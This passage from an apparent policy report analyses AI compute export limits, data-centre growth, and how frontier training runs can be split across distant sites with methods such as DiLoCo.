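Epoch AI expects its estimates for past record holders to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true capacity 80% of the time, and within three months of the true date. The ranking also depends on whether one measures electrical power or computing power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts in November 2026 and Colossus 2 at 946, but Colossus 2 had more computing power.

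BIS forecast the growth of data centres rather well, since its national approval ceiling would have stayed at roughly a fifth of the size of the largest site for two years. The ceiling would also have lagged the largest site by close to the 12 months BIS was aiming for. It would have reached 100,000 H100s in October 2025, 13 months after the first site of that size, and 270,000 in October 2026, about 16 months after the largest site passed that level. The lag would have grown in 2027, because the ceiling was to stay at 320,000 all year while the largest site was on course to more than double.

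A site can be much larger than the biggest training run on it. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, wrote in a filing that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, and described renting capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (quoted in Willison, 2026). A developer might also join several sites for one run, as the next section explains. So the size of the largest site is a useful estimate of the size of a frontier cluster, but it could be too high or too low.

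Some data centres in the middle group already have more computing power than the rule would have allowed a single company. Epoch AI estimates that the DayOne Nusajaya site in Malaysia grew from 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026. A company with national approval could have had at most 120,000 in Malaysia at that point. An American company relying on the 7% limit would have needed 4 million worldwide to own the whole site. The estimate is less certain than those for the record holders, and the chips may belong to several companies, each of which would have had its own limit.

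The planned Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI will use chips owned by the Emirati company G42, would have exceeded the limits later. Epoch AI projected 250,000 H100-equivalents there by December 2026, just under the ceiling for that quarter. It projected 2 million for January 2028, more than six times the ceiling for 2027.

### Fixed quotas and growing owners

A fixed quota would have become tighter every year. The country quota of 50,000 H100s equalled half the capacity of the largest data centre in September 2024, when Colossus 1 had 100,000. By November 2026, it equalled 3% of the capacity of the largest data centre. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the largest training run in 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 50 times the country quota.

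Under a share limit, the allowance grows with the owner's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. The limit would have applied to OpenAI's suppliers, which own the chips, but if OpenAI had owned them, its 7% allowance would have risen from about 7,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 27,000 a year later and 122,000 at the end of 2025. Those 122,000 could do 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

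Whether the limit also loosens relative to the frontier depends on how fast the owner's compute grows. If it multiplies by *g* each year and the compute needed for a frontier run multiplies by 5, the ratio of the allowance to a frontier run multiplies by *g* ÷ 5. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, so its hypothetical allowance would have fallen slightly behind. If an owner's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds the computing power of new chips is increasing, the ratio would halve every year.

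The share limit looks looser when compared with the largest data centre, which grew 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's 7% would have equalled 27% of the largest site at the end of 2024 and 26% at the end of 2025. The two comparisons differ partly because developers have also made runs larger by training for longer, which takes no extra chips. So a share limit gets looser in absolute terms, but relative to the frontier it stays about as tight for the fastest-growing companies and gets tighter for the rest.

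### Compute for everything else

A developer cannot normally spend all its compute on one run. Before a final run, it tests ideas in smaller experiments, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate how much of three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute went to the final runs of released models:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
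|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Because these figures are shares of spending, and final runs tend to keep chips busier than experiments do, final runs probably account for a higher share of the actual operations. The error bars are also wide, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are left out.

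Serving users takes a lot more of the computing power. Suppose a developer with 320,000 H100s uses half to serve users, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025, and 9.6% of the rest for final training runs. Those runs get the equivalent of about 15,000 chips working all year, which at 40% utilisation do 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a fifth of what the developer could do in a 90-day run on all its chips, and it has to cover every model released that year. If final runs get MiniMax's share instead of 9.6%, the total is 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For a developer with a country's whole quota of 50,000 chips, the two totals are 3 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower one is slightly smaller than the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

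Reinforcement learning lowers the total further. In this stage the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good attempts, so the chips spend much of their time generating text, which uses little of their arithmetic capacity. Denain and Wu put utilisation in reinforcement learning at 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At 10% utilisation, a developer that splits a 90-day run evenly between pre-training and reinforcement learning gets about 63% as many operations as one that spends all 90 days on pre-training at 40%.

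The total compute of the leading developers is therefore a more realistic comparison than their largest runs. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading developers at the end of 2025 ranged from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI (90% interval 551,000–700,000) to 1.74 million for OpenAI (1.25–2.19 million). A developer confined to the 320,000 ceiling in 2027 would have had about half the compute that SpaceXAI had more than a year earlier.

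A developer could get around this in two ways. One backed by a government might have few customers to serve, so it could spend nine months on experiments and then put nearly all its chips into one run for three months. A developer could also serve its users from chips in another country, leaving more of the local allowance for training. Neither is far-fetched, so a ceiling of 320,000 would probably have made a Grok 4-sized run difficult but not impossible.

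### Better algorithms

Training methods also improve, so a developer with a fixed number of chips can build a better model each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months. The paper measured how well models predict text, so the rate may differ for abilities such as programming.

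At that rate, a developer with 50,000 H100s would need about 14 months of progress in algorithms to match Grok 4, with a range of roughly 8 to 24 months. The developer's 90-day run would be about 3.3 times smaller than Grok 4's, a gap of 1.7 halvings. It would still fall further behind the newest models, because leading companies benefit from better algorithms too and their compute keeps growing.

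Training compute is also only a rough guide to which model is best at a given time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that observers did not judge Grok 4 much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and that some suspect xAI lacked the other labs' algorithmic improvements. If the speculative estimate of Claude Opus 4's training compute is about right, a developer with 70,000 H100s could have done a run of that size in just over two months.

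But those improvements also require compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute in the final training run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but probably more in total when experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A developer under a tight ceiling would have fewer chips for experiments as well as a smaller final run, so it would depend more on what others had already discovered.

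Copying is much cheaper. Developers can read published research, train on the outputs of leading models, or learn that something is possible. Denain and Wu suggest this may be why MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs, and cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai does not fit the pattern, and they consider the evidence from three companies inconclusive. Still, at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour they assume, MiniMax's R&D budget would have been enough to rent 5,400 to 10,700 H800s for a year, and Z.ai's 8,200 to 16,400. Even at $1.50, the two companies together would have needed little more than half of one country's quota.

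## Does a frontier model have to be trained in one place?

A frontier model does not have to be trained in one place. Google, OpenAI and Meta have all trained large models across several data centres. Nvidia lost less than 4% of its training speed in a test across sites about 1,000 km apart, but it used only 3,072 chips. That appears to be the longest distance with a published measurement for training in which the sites combine their results at every step. Nobody seems to have published results for a frontier run over such a distance, so the case that one would work rests largely on calculation.

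The AI Diffusion Rule's 7% limit applied to each middle-group country separately, so its effect on training depends on whether a run can be spread across countries. An American company with 3 million H100-equivalents could have put 210,000 of them in one of these countries and, under a separate 25% limit, 750,000 in the whole group. If a run had to happen on one site, the company could have used at most 210,000 chips in the group for it. If the company could join sites in four countries, the 25% limit would have been the main restriction. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 750,000 H100s can do about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than four times the estimate for Grok 4.

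### How developers divide a run

The text in a training batch is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each step, the chips process one batch and calculate a gradient, which has one number for each parameter, showing how to change it. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs a new gradient of a trillion numbers at every step.

A large model does not fit on one chip, and one chip would take far too long to process a batch. Developers therefore divide the work in several ways at once. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an analysis from 2024, describes four:

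- Tensor parallelism divides individual calculations. A model's work consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and each chip handles part of a grid. The chips have to combine their results after every one or two multiplications.
- Expert parallelism suits "mixture-of-experts" models, whose layers contain many sub-networks (experts), with each token passing through only a few. Different chips hold different experts, so every such layer involves sending tokens out to the experts and collecting the results.
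- Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to different groups of chips. Each group sends its output to the next. To keep the later groups from sitting idle, developers cut the batch into microbatches and send them through one after another.
- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a copy of the model and different data. The groups work independently for the whole step, then combine their gradients so that all the copies stay identical.

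The number of chips is the product of these divisions. For Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, the developers used 64 copies of the model, cut each copy into 8 pipeline stages, and divided each stage's calculations among 8 chips, for a total of 4,096 chips.

Distance slows some of the four methods much more than others. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre. In Epoch AI's simplified model, a network with 120 layers needs 480 tensor-parallel exchanges in each step. If each exchange travelled 1,000 km, the signal delay alone would add 2.4 seconds to every step. Data parallelism can work with one exchange per step, which would add about 10 milliseconds for the round trip.

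*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta arranges its training runs on more than 100,000 GPUs. Each building contains several zones, and connections are fastest within a zone.

| Form of parallelism | What the chips exchange | How often | Where Meta uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results of multiplications | After every one or two multiplications | Within a zone |
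| Expert | Tokens going to and from experts | In every layer with experts | Within a zone |
| Pipeline | Outputs of layers, and their gradients on the way back | Twice per microbatch for each block of layers | Between zones, about 5 km apart at most |
| Data | Gradients and updated parameters | Once or twice per step for each parameter | Between buildings |

With this arrangement, only 11.3% of the traffic in Meta's large runs travels between buildings. Much of that can also happen in the background, because the chips can send one layer's gradient while they are still calculating another's.

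Data parallelism is not always the best choice for the long links. Its traffic grows with the total number of parameters, so it rises when a developer adds experts. Pipeline traffic grows with the number of microbatches but not with the number of experts. Li and colleagues tested both methods on links with a sixteenth of the capacity the chips could have used. For a model with 17 billion parameters and no experts, data parallelism between the clusters was 28% faster. For a 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster. Both tests were small (64 and 128 GPUs), but the second is relevant because many frontier models now use experts.

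### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

In 2025, Epoch AI worked out what it would take to run data parallelism over thousands of kilometres, with sites exchanging gradients at every training step. It studied this because training clusters could need 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than the largest US power plant can supply, while many smaller gas plants have spare capacity. Its hypothetical design placed data centres beside 23 of these plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts available, and connected them with a 4,800 km ring of fibre.

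The design is for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP over 100 days, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Whether the network can keep up depends on how long each exchange takes compared with a training step.

- At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run has about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can take about 4.8 seconds.
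- At 5 microseconds per kilometre, a signal needs 24 milliseconds to go round the ring. The switches at 23 sites add less than one millisecond in total.
- The gradient has 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or about 1.15 petabits. Over links that carry 6 petabits per second, sending it takes about 0.19 seconds.

The exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds, less than 5% of a step. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

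Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with about $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion and the racks of chips another $150 billion, so the network would account for about 0.2% of the total.

Which assumptions does this depend on? If we leave out the signal delay, the extra time as a fraction of computing time is

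(8 ÷ 3) × S × C ÷ (B × W)

where S is the number of parameters divided by the number each token uses, C is the number of operations per second the cluster actually achieves, B is the number of tokens in a batch, and W is the capacity of each link in bits per second. The 8 ÷ 3 comes from 16 bits sent per parameter and about 6 operations per token for each parameter in use. With Epoch AI's values (S = 18, C = 5.6 × 10²¹, B = 1.1 × 10⁹, W = 6 × 10¹⁵), the result is about 4%. The size of the model cancels out, and so does the length of the run.

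The assumption about batch size is the weakest of these. A larger batch means fewer exchanges, but above the "critical batch size", extra tokens in a batch improve the model very little. Epoch AI got its figure of 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from experiments in which the critical size grew with the square root of the amount of training data. The largest batch for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024, had 63 million tokens. With batches that small, each step of the 10-gigawatt run would take about 0.27 seconds, and exchanges of 0.22 seconds would make training take nearly 80% longer.

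Capacity is easier to buy. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives 16 to 48 petabits per second as an example of the capacity between two Meta data centre regions, which is 3 to 8 times what Epoch AI assumed. These links are probably much shorter than most of those in Epoch AI's ring, since Meta says Prometheus will consist of several buildings in one larger region.

The design also assumes almost perfect transmission. Epoch AI allows for about one lost packet per exchange, which adds about a millisecond. Li and colleagues report that Meta loses packets between regions more than 20 times as often as within a building. When they simulated a loss rate of 0.02%, increasing the delay on each link from 50 to 1,000 microseconds (200 km of fibre) made training with data parallelism 30% slower. Without losses, the same increase made it 7% slower. Losses do more harm on longer links because the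 usual protocol resends everything from the lost packet onwards, and a longer link has more data in transit. Better protocols would help, but 5% looks optimistic for an untuned network.

Epoch AI also made the design harder than necessary by assuming that no communication happens in the background and that the whole cluster does pre-training. In practice, developers would spend much of that compute on reinforcement learning and generating training data, which are easier to spread across sites. Developers can also let each site train alone for many steps between exchanges, which greatly reduces traffic, as the next section explains.

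### What companies have built and measured

Nvidia ran the clearest test of whether distance slows training. It trained Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model, on 3,072 GPUs in one data centre, and then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. Training across the two sites ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%.

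The engineers did this by exchanging gradients in three stages. The chips at each site first combined their gradients locally, then the two sites exchanged the combined results, and finally each site distributed the total among its own chips. The engineers also split the data into chunks and sent them while other work continued. The measured round-trip delay was 21 milliseconds, about twice what 1,000 km of fibre would cause, so the cable's route or the equipment along it must have added the rest. Designs that estimate delay from distances on a map can therefore underestimate it.

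This is good evidence that 1,000 km is not too far in itself, but weaker evidence about frontier runs. The cluster for GPT-6 reportedly had more than 30 times as many GPUs, and faster ones. The formula above implies that the links must get faster in proportion to the cluster unless the batch grows too. Nemotron-4 is also not a mixture-of-experts model, so it has fewer parameters to send per unit of computation than a typical frontier model.

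Google has the longest record of training large models across data centres. *Gemini* (2023) describes training Gemini Ultra this way, with data parallelism between groups of chips and other forms of parallelism within each group. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with several groups of 8,960 chips. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. Hardware failed several times an hour, but the software could continue without the affected chips after tens of seconds, while earlier versions had waited ten minutes or more.

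*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares that 93% with 97% for the first Gemini, which Google trained at a smaller scale. The lost time came from failures and from recovering after them, so neither figure measures the effect of distance. Google has not said how far apart the buildings were. Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 used two to four buildings close together, perhaps on one campus. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes three Google sites around Omaha about 15 miles from each other and a fourth about 50 miles away, and a similar group in Ohio. By April 2026, Google Cloud was saying that it could connect more than a million of its newest chips across multiple sites for training, though this does not show that it has done so in an actual run.

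OpenAI has disclosed even less. It confirmed using several clusters to train GPT-4.5, according to Lockwood, who keeps notes on large computing systems. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on what these methods mean for governance, notes that the distances between the clusters are not public.

Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's compute, has built a dedicated network between its data centres. It connects a site in Wisconsin to one in Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft says it has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre and that several sites can work on one training job, but it doesn't say how much efficiency is lost by splitting the job. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says in the same piece that "nobody's really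 run into that problem yet", referring to the need to train across regions. Microsoft may therefore have built the network before anyone needed it for that purpose.

Meta has published the most about the problems of training a model across several buildings. It trained Llama 3 in one building with 16,000 GPUs, and Llama 4 across several with more than 100,000. The links between those buildings were at the short end of the range Meta considers, which starts at around 10 km. To study longer links, Li and colleagues put spools of up to 500 km of fibre between clusters of H100s. The time GPUs took to exchange data generally grew in proportion to the distance, and the largest exchanges among 16 GPUs needed manual tuning beyond 100 km. Li and colleagues measured single exchanges, not a full training run, and used simulations to estimate how the delays would affect a job on 100,000 GPUs.

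Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, which simulated data parallelism between two sites with up to 8,192 GPUs in total. For a model with 175 billion parameters, training on H100s took about 26 times as long with the sites 1,000 km apart as with them 0.3 km apart. On the older A100s it took about 4 times as long, because slower chips leave more time for communication. They conclude that the best distance between sites is 10 to 100 km.

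How can 1,000 km make training 26 times slower in a simulation and 4% slower in a real test? The simulated chips exchanged gradients layer by layer, in many small messages. A message of 100 megabytes takes one millisecond to send at the simulated link speed, but five milliseconds to arrive. More bandwidth can't fix that, and doubling it improved the overlap between computing and communication by at most 0.66%. The simulation also treats each data centre as a single large GPU, and leaves out the bundling of gradients into fewer messages. The result is a fair warning about software written for one building, but Nvidia's test is much better evidence about what good engineers can achieve. (The simulation's authors work for Corning, which makes optical fibre, and their paper also promotes hollow-core fibre, in which signals travel faster. It reduced the 26-fold slowdown to about 17-fold.)

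| Case | Setup | Distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, real test | 3,072 GPUs, two sites | about 1,000 km | under 4% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 chips | not public | 6.6% of time, from failures |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Over 100,000 GPUs, several buildings | around 10 km or more | not public |
| Meta, simulation | 100,000 GPUs | 200 km per link | 7%, or 30% with lost packets |
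| Microsoft, network | Wisconsin and Atlanta | about 1,100 km | not public |
| Corning, simulation | 8,192 GPUs, exchange at every layer | 1,000 km | 26 times as long |
| Epoch AI, design | 3.7 million GPUs, 23 sites | 4,800 km ring | up to 5% |

### The limit on very large runs

Even on one site, a developer cannot keep enlarging a training run just by adding chips. As the run grows, the developer has to split each calculation into smaller pieces across more chips, and eventually the chips spend longer moving data than doing arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this would start to waste a lot of computing power at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run. That is 40 times the estimate for Grok 4. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they would reach that size in late 2027.

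Beyond that is a harder limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall. Larger models usually need more steps, and each step involves a series of exchanges that cannot overlap. In a run of fixed length, the steps eventually become too short for the signals to arrive in time. For a model with N parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the condition is

N ≤ T × B ÷ (80 × L × t)

where T is the length of the run in seconds, B is the number of tokens in a batch, L is the number of layers and t is the delay of one exchange. With three months, 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds, N comes to about 400 trillion parameters, or a run of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

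By the same formula, tensor parallelism would work badly over long distances. Over 1,000 km, which adds a delay of 5 milliseconds, the largest possible model would have about 0.7 trillion parameters and the largest run would use about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the compute estimated for Claude Opus 4.

Both limits rise if developers can use larger batches. Epoch AI found that, under one published rule for batch size, efficiency would start to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. The 10-gigawatt design relies on larger batches because its training run is more than twice the original limit. If larger batches turn out not to work well, the biggest single sites will also have problems, though training across distant sites will be affected more.

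### Borders and oceans

Crossing a land border adds no delay. Poland, Czechia, Austria and Hungary were all in the middle group, and the straight-line distance from Warsaw through Prague and Vienna to Budapest is about 1,000 km. An American company with 3 million H100-equivalents could have spread its 750,000 across those four countries. At the American construction costs in Epoch AI's design, laying the fibre would cost around $60 million, compared with well over $10 billion for the chips.

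Training across an ocean is harder because submarine cables carry much less data than cables on land. When companies dig a trench on land, most of the cost is labour, so they lay hundreds or thousands of fibre pairs at once. Patel and colleagues write that submarine cables often have only 8 to 12 pairs, since each extra pair adds a lot to the cost. MAREA, a cable across the Atlantic, can carry 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of what Epoch AI assumed for each link. Sending the gradient from the 10-gigawatt design through it would take almost six seconds, longer than the training step.

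A smaller run needs less. If we scale Epoch AI's design down to 750,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation and keep its other proportions, the model has about 16 trillion parameters and a critical batch size of about 500 million tokens. The table shows how much time the transfers would add at that batch size and at DeepSeek-V3's if none of them happened in the background.

| Capacity of each link | Comparison | Added time, 500 million tokens | Added time, 63 million tokens |
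|---|---|---|---|
| 6 petabits per second | Epoch AI's design | 0.5% | 4% |
| 1 petabit | What Patel and colleagues expected between regions | 3% | 23% |
| 400 terabits | Microsoft's stated maximum for its network | 7% | 57% |
| 200 terabits | All of MAREA | 14% | 113% |
| 51 terabits | One fibre pair on Meta's network | 54% | 440% |

Signal delay would matter much less than capacity. A signal takes about 70 milliseconds to cross 7,000 km of ocean and return, which is under 1% of a nine-second step. In 2024, Patel and colleagues thought the 43-millisecond round trip across the United States would be hard to overcome in ordinary synchronous training. That seems too pessimistic if the sites exchange data only once per step, but it's right for software that makes many exchanges in sequence.

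So a developer that had an entire transatlantic cable to itself and used very large batches might be able to train across an ocean, but few developers could get such a cable. Capacity is also limited in some places on land. According to Patel and colleagues, large cloud companies sometimes have only two to four fibre pairs in cities outside the United States where fibre is scarce. With equipment like Meta's, those pairs can carry about 100 to 200 terabits per second.

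Training across borders also creates security and political risks. In the usual form of data parallelism between sites, each site has a full copy of the model, so a company training in four countries has four copies to protect. Any of the four governments could interrupt the run by cutting the power or the fibre. The remaining sites could continue with fewer chips if the training software allows it, as Google's does within its own runs.

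The AI Diffusion Rule's separate ban on frontier training would have barred companies from training the largest closed models this way without BIS's permission, even if only a small share of the run took place in Poland. If the ban had not existed, or if BIS could not have detected violations, the 7% limit alone would have done little to stop a company large enough to build in several neighbouring countries. A later section covers how current US rules treat linked data centres.

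### Why companies still prefer large single sites

Companies design data centres to keep chips close together. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company built its Atlanta data centre on two storeys to shorten the cables between racks. Each such site operates as a single cluster, and the network between sites is for jobs too large for one site. Meta (2026) describes Hyperion, which it is building in Louisiana, as 11 buildings on one site with room to grow to 5 gigawatts.

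One reason to use a single site is that synchronous training goes at the pace of its slowest part. Patel and colleagues point out that a single chip running 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slower, and every extra link can also fail. Splitting a run also complicates the software and means dealing with several utilities and permitting authorities. Epoch AI adds that a single site is safer if training methods change, because any method that works across distant sites also works at one, but a new method that needs much more communication might work only at one.

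When Meta outgrew its existing campuses, it looked for new sites as close to them as possible. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) describes searching outwards, up to a maximum distance, until the company found a region with enough capacity. Links longer than 150 km need large amplifier stations along the route, which require their own construction and planning permits. Meta's first links were short enough not to need these stations. Even so, the connection between one pair of AI sites had twice the capacity of the global network Meta had spent ten years building.

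Companies split training runs across sites mostly because it is hard to get enough electricity at one site. Epoch AI found that US requests to connect loads of 200 megawatts or more were taking over 55 months, and that utilities hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. It expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt where they can, and to join several sites for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

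A 7% limit would have affected a large American company much as a shortage of power would. The company would have preferred one big campus in Malaysia, but would have built several smaller ones in neighbouring countries if it had to. If its engineers were good, the extra fibre and lost efficiency would probably have raised its costs by a few percent. The delay in getting permits for several sites might well have raised them more.

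## How far apart can sites be if they exchange updates rarely?

Sites that exchange updates rarely enough could be on opposite sides of the world. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel 20,000 km through optical fibre, which hardly matters if the sites only exchange data every few minutes. Bandwidth is a bigger constraint, and so is the quality of the finished model, which training separate copies can reduce because their weights diverge between updates. In published tests with a few sites and up to 10 billion parameters, the loss of quality was small or zero. Frontier models are much larger, and nobody seems to have published a comparison at that size.

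### How DiLoCo works

Ordinary data parallelism makes all the sites combine their gradients at every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed letting each site train alone for a while instead. The name stands for "distributed low-communication", and most later methods build on it. The number of steps between exchanges is H, and one round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
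2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps, with an ordinary optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters).
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends the difference.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the shared model, and the next round starts from the result.

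With M sites, if θ is the shared model at the start of the round and θₘ is site m's copy at the end, the average is

Δ = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

and the outer optimiser turns θ and Δ into the new shared model.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, meaning it carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that has been falling for several rounds will fall below 0.92. Plain averaging performed poorly in the 2023 experiments.

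The main DiLoCo experiment trained a model with 150 million parameters on eight workers that exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism with the same compute and number of steps reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. This comparison slightly favors DiLoCo, because data parallelism had to use a batch eight times the normal size. Training with a normal batch for eight times as many steps used the same compute and reached 14.72, but took eight times as long.

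### The traffic for one model

The previous section's example run on 750,000 H100s trained a model with 16 trillion parameters in steps of about nine seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, one full set of updates is 256 terabits. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) points out that a single DiLoCo exchange requires exactly as much communication as a single exchange in data parallelism, so DiLoCo's whole saving comes from making fewer exchanges.

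| | H = 1 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between exchanges | 9 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Data each site sends per exchange | 256 terabits | 256 terabits |
| Average rate | 28 terabits per second | 0.28 terabits per second |
| Length of the run on a link of 1 terabit per second, if the chips wait | 29 times as long | 1.28 times as long |

These figures are for two sites. Four sites that pass their data round a ring would each send 1.5 times as much.

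A 28% slowdown is still large, but most of it is avoidable. The link in the last column sits idle for 15 minutes, then carries all the data at once while hundreds of thousands of chips wait.

### Spreading the traffic out

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) made three changes to DiLoCo. Sites exchange the model one fragment at a time, which keeps the traffic steady. Their chips keep training while a fragment is in transit, and they send each number in 4 bits instead of 16. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the combined saving at about 100-fold compared with basic data parallelism.

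The changes depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that when a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained with the second change but not the first, training broke down after roughly 500 to 900 steps, depending on the settings. Late updates are apparently tolerable if each one changes only a small part of the model.

Even with these changes, all the sites had to keep the same pace, so one slow or broken site could hold up the rest. Google removed that requirement in April 2026. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which each group of chips (a "learner") trains without waiting for the others. A central program collects fragments from whichever learners are ready, allows a short grace period for slower ones, gives more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends back the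 updated fragment.

In a test that mixed two generations of Google's chips, a model averaged 51.4 on text benchmarks when the program went ahead as soon as one of the eight learners was ready. Adding the grace period raised the average to 55.3, compared with 54.4 when the program waited for all eight.

In its experiments, Google divided each model into 24 fragments. At every step the learners sent one fragment, which had two steps to arrive. In the 16-trillion-parameter example, each fragment would have 18 seconds to arrive, and the traffic in each direction would be 1.2 terabits per second at 16 bits per parameter, or 0.3 at 4 bits. This would use less than 1% of the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

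Google simulated training a model with 5 billion parameters across eight data centres, with one-second steps. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, data parallelism needs 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3, and the 4-bit version needs 0.84.

Google also ran a real test, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States. The links between them ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary for Google's website (Douillard, 2026). Training over these links, which many companies could rent, was about as fast as in a single data centre. It was also more than 20 times as fast as data parallelism over the same links, but this comparison is less useful. The researchers call it "somewhat contrived", since anyone planning to use data parallelism would arrange for more bandwidth.

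Google had a reason to develop this method even for chips at a single site, because chip failures interrupt training on large clusters. If each chip fails about once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure roughly every 26 seconds. In a simulation of such a cluster, chips spent 88% of their time on useful work when divided among eight separate learners, compared with 58% under data parallelism with software that could drop the broken parts. So the largest companies may adopt low-communication training on their own campuses, and would then have tested software ready if a government made them split up their chips.

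### The loss of quality

Google also compared the finished models. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 68.0 on text benchmarks against 67.8 for data parallelism, and 55.3 against 56.2 on image benchmarks. The largest gap on these benchmarks was on images at 5 billion parameters (47.2 against 49.3). After some further training to make it useful as an assistant, another 5-billion-parameter Decoupled DiLoCo model scored lower than its data-parallel counterpart on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but much higher on mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). Because the differences go both ways, they are probably mostly noise, and they don't suggest a serious general loss.

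Scaling studies are a better guide because they show whether exchanging updates less often hurts larger models more. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of seven sizes, tuning the settings for each, with sites exchanging updates every 30 steps. They compared the final loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) with that of data parallelism.

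| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as the model grows, and with two sites it disappears. The researchers predicted that DiLoCo would do slightly better than data parallelism for larger models, and it did at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. They also found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches, which helps because batch size was the weakest assumption in Epoch AI's design for training across distant sites.

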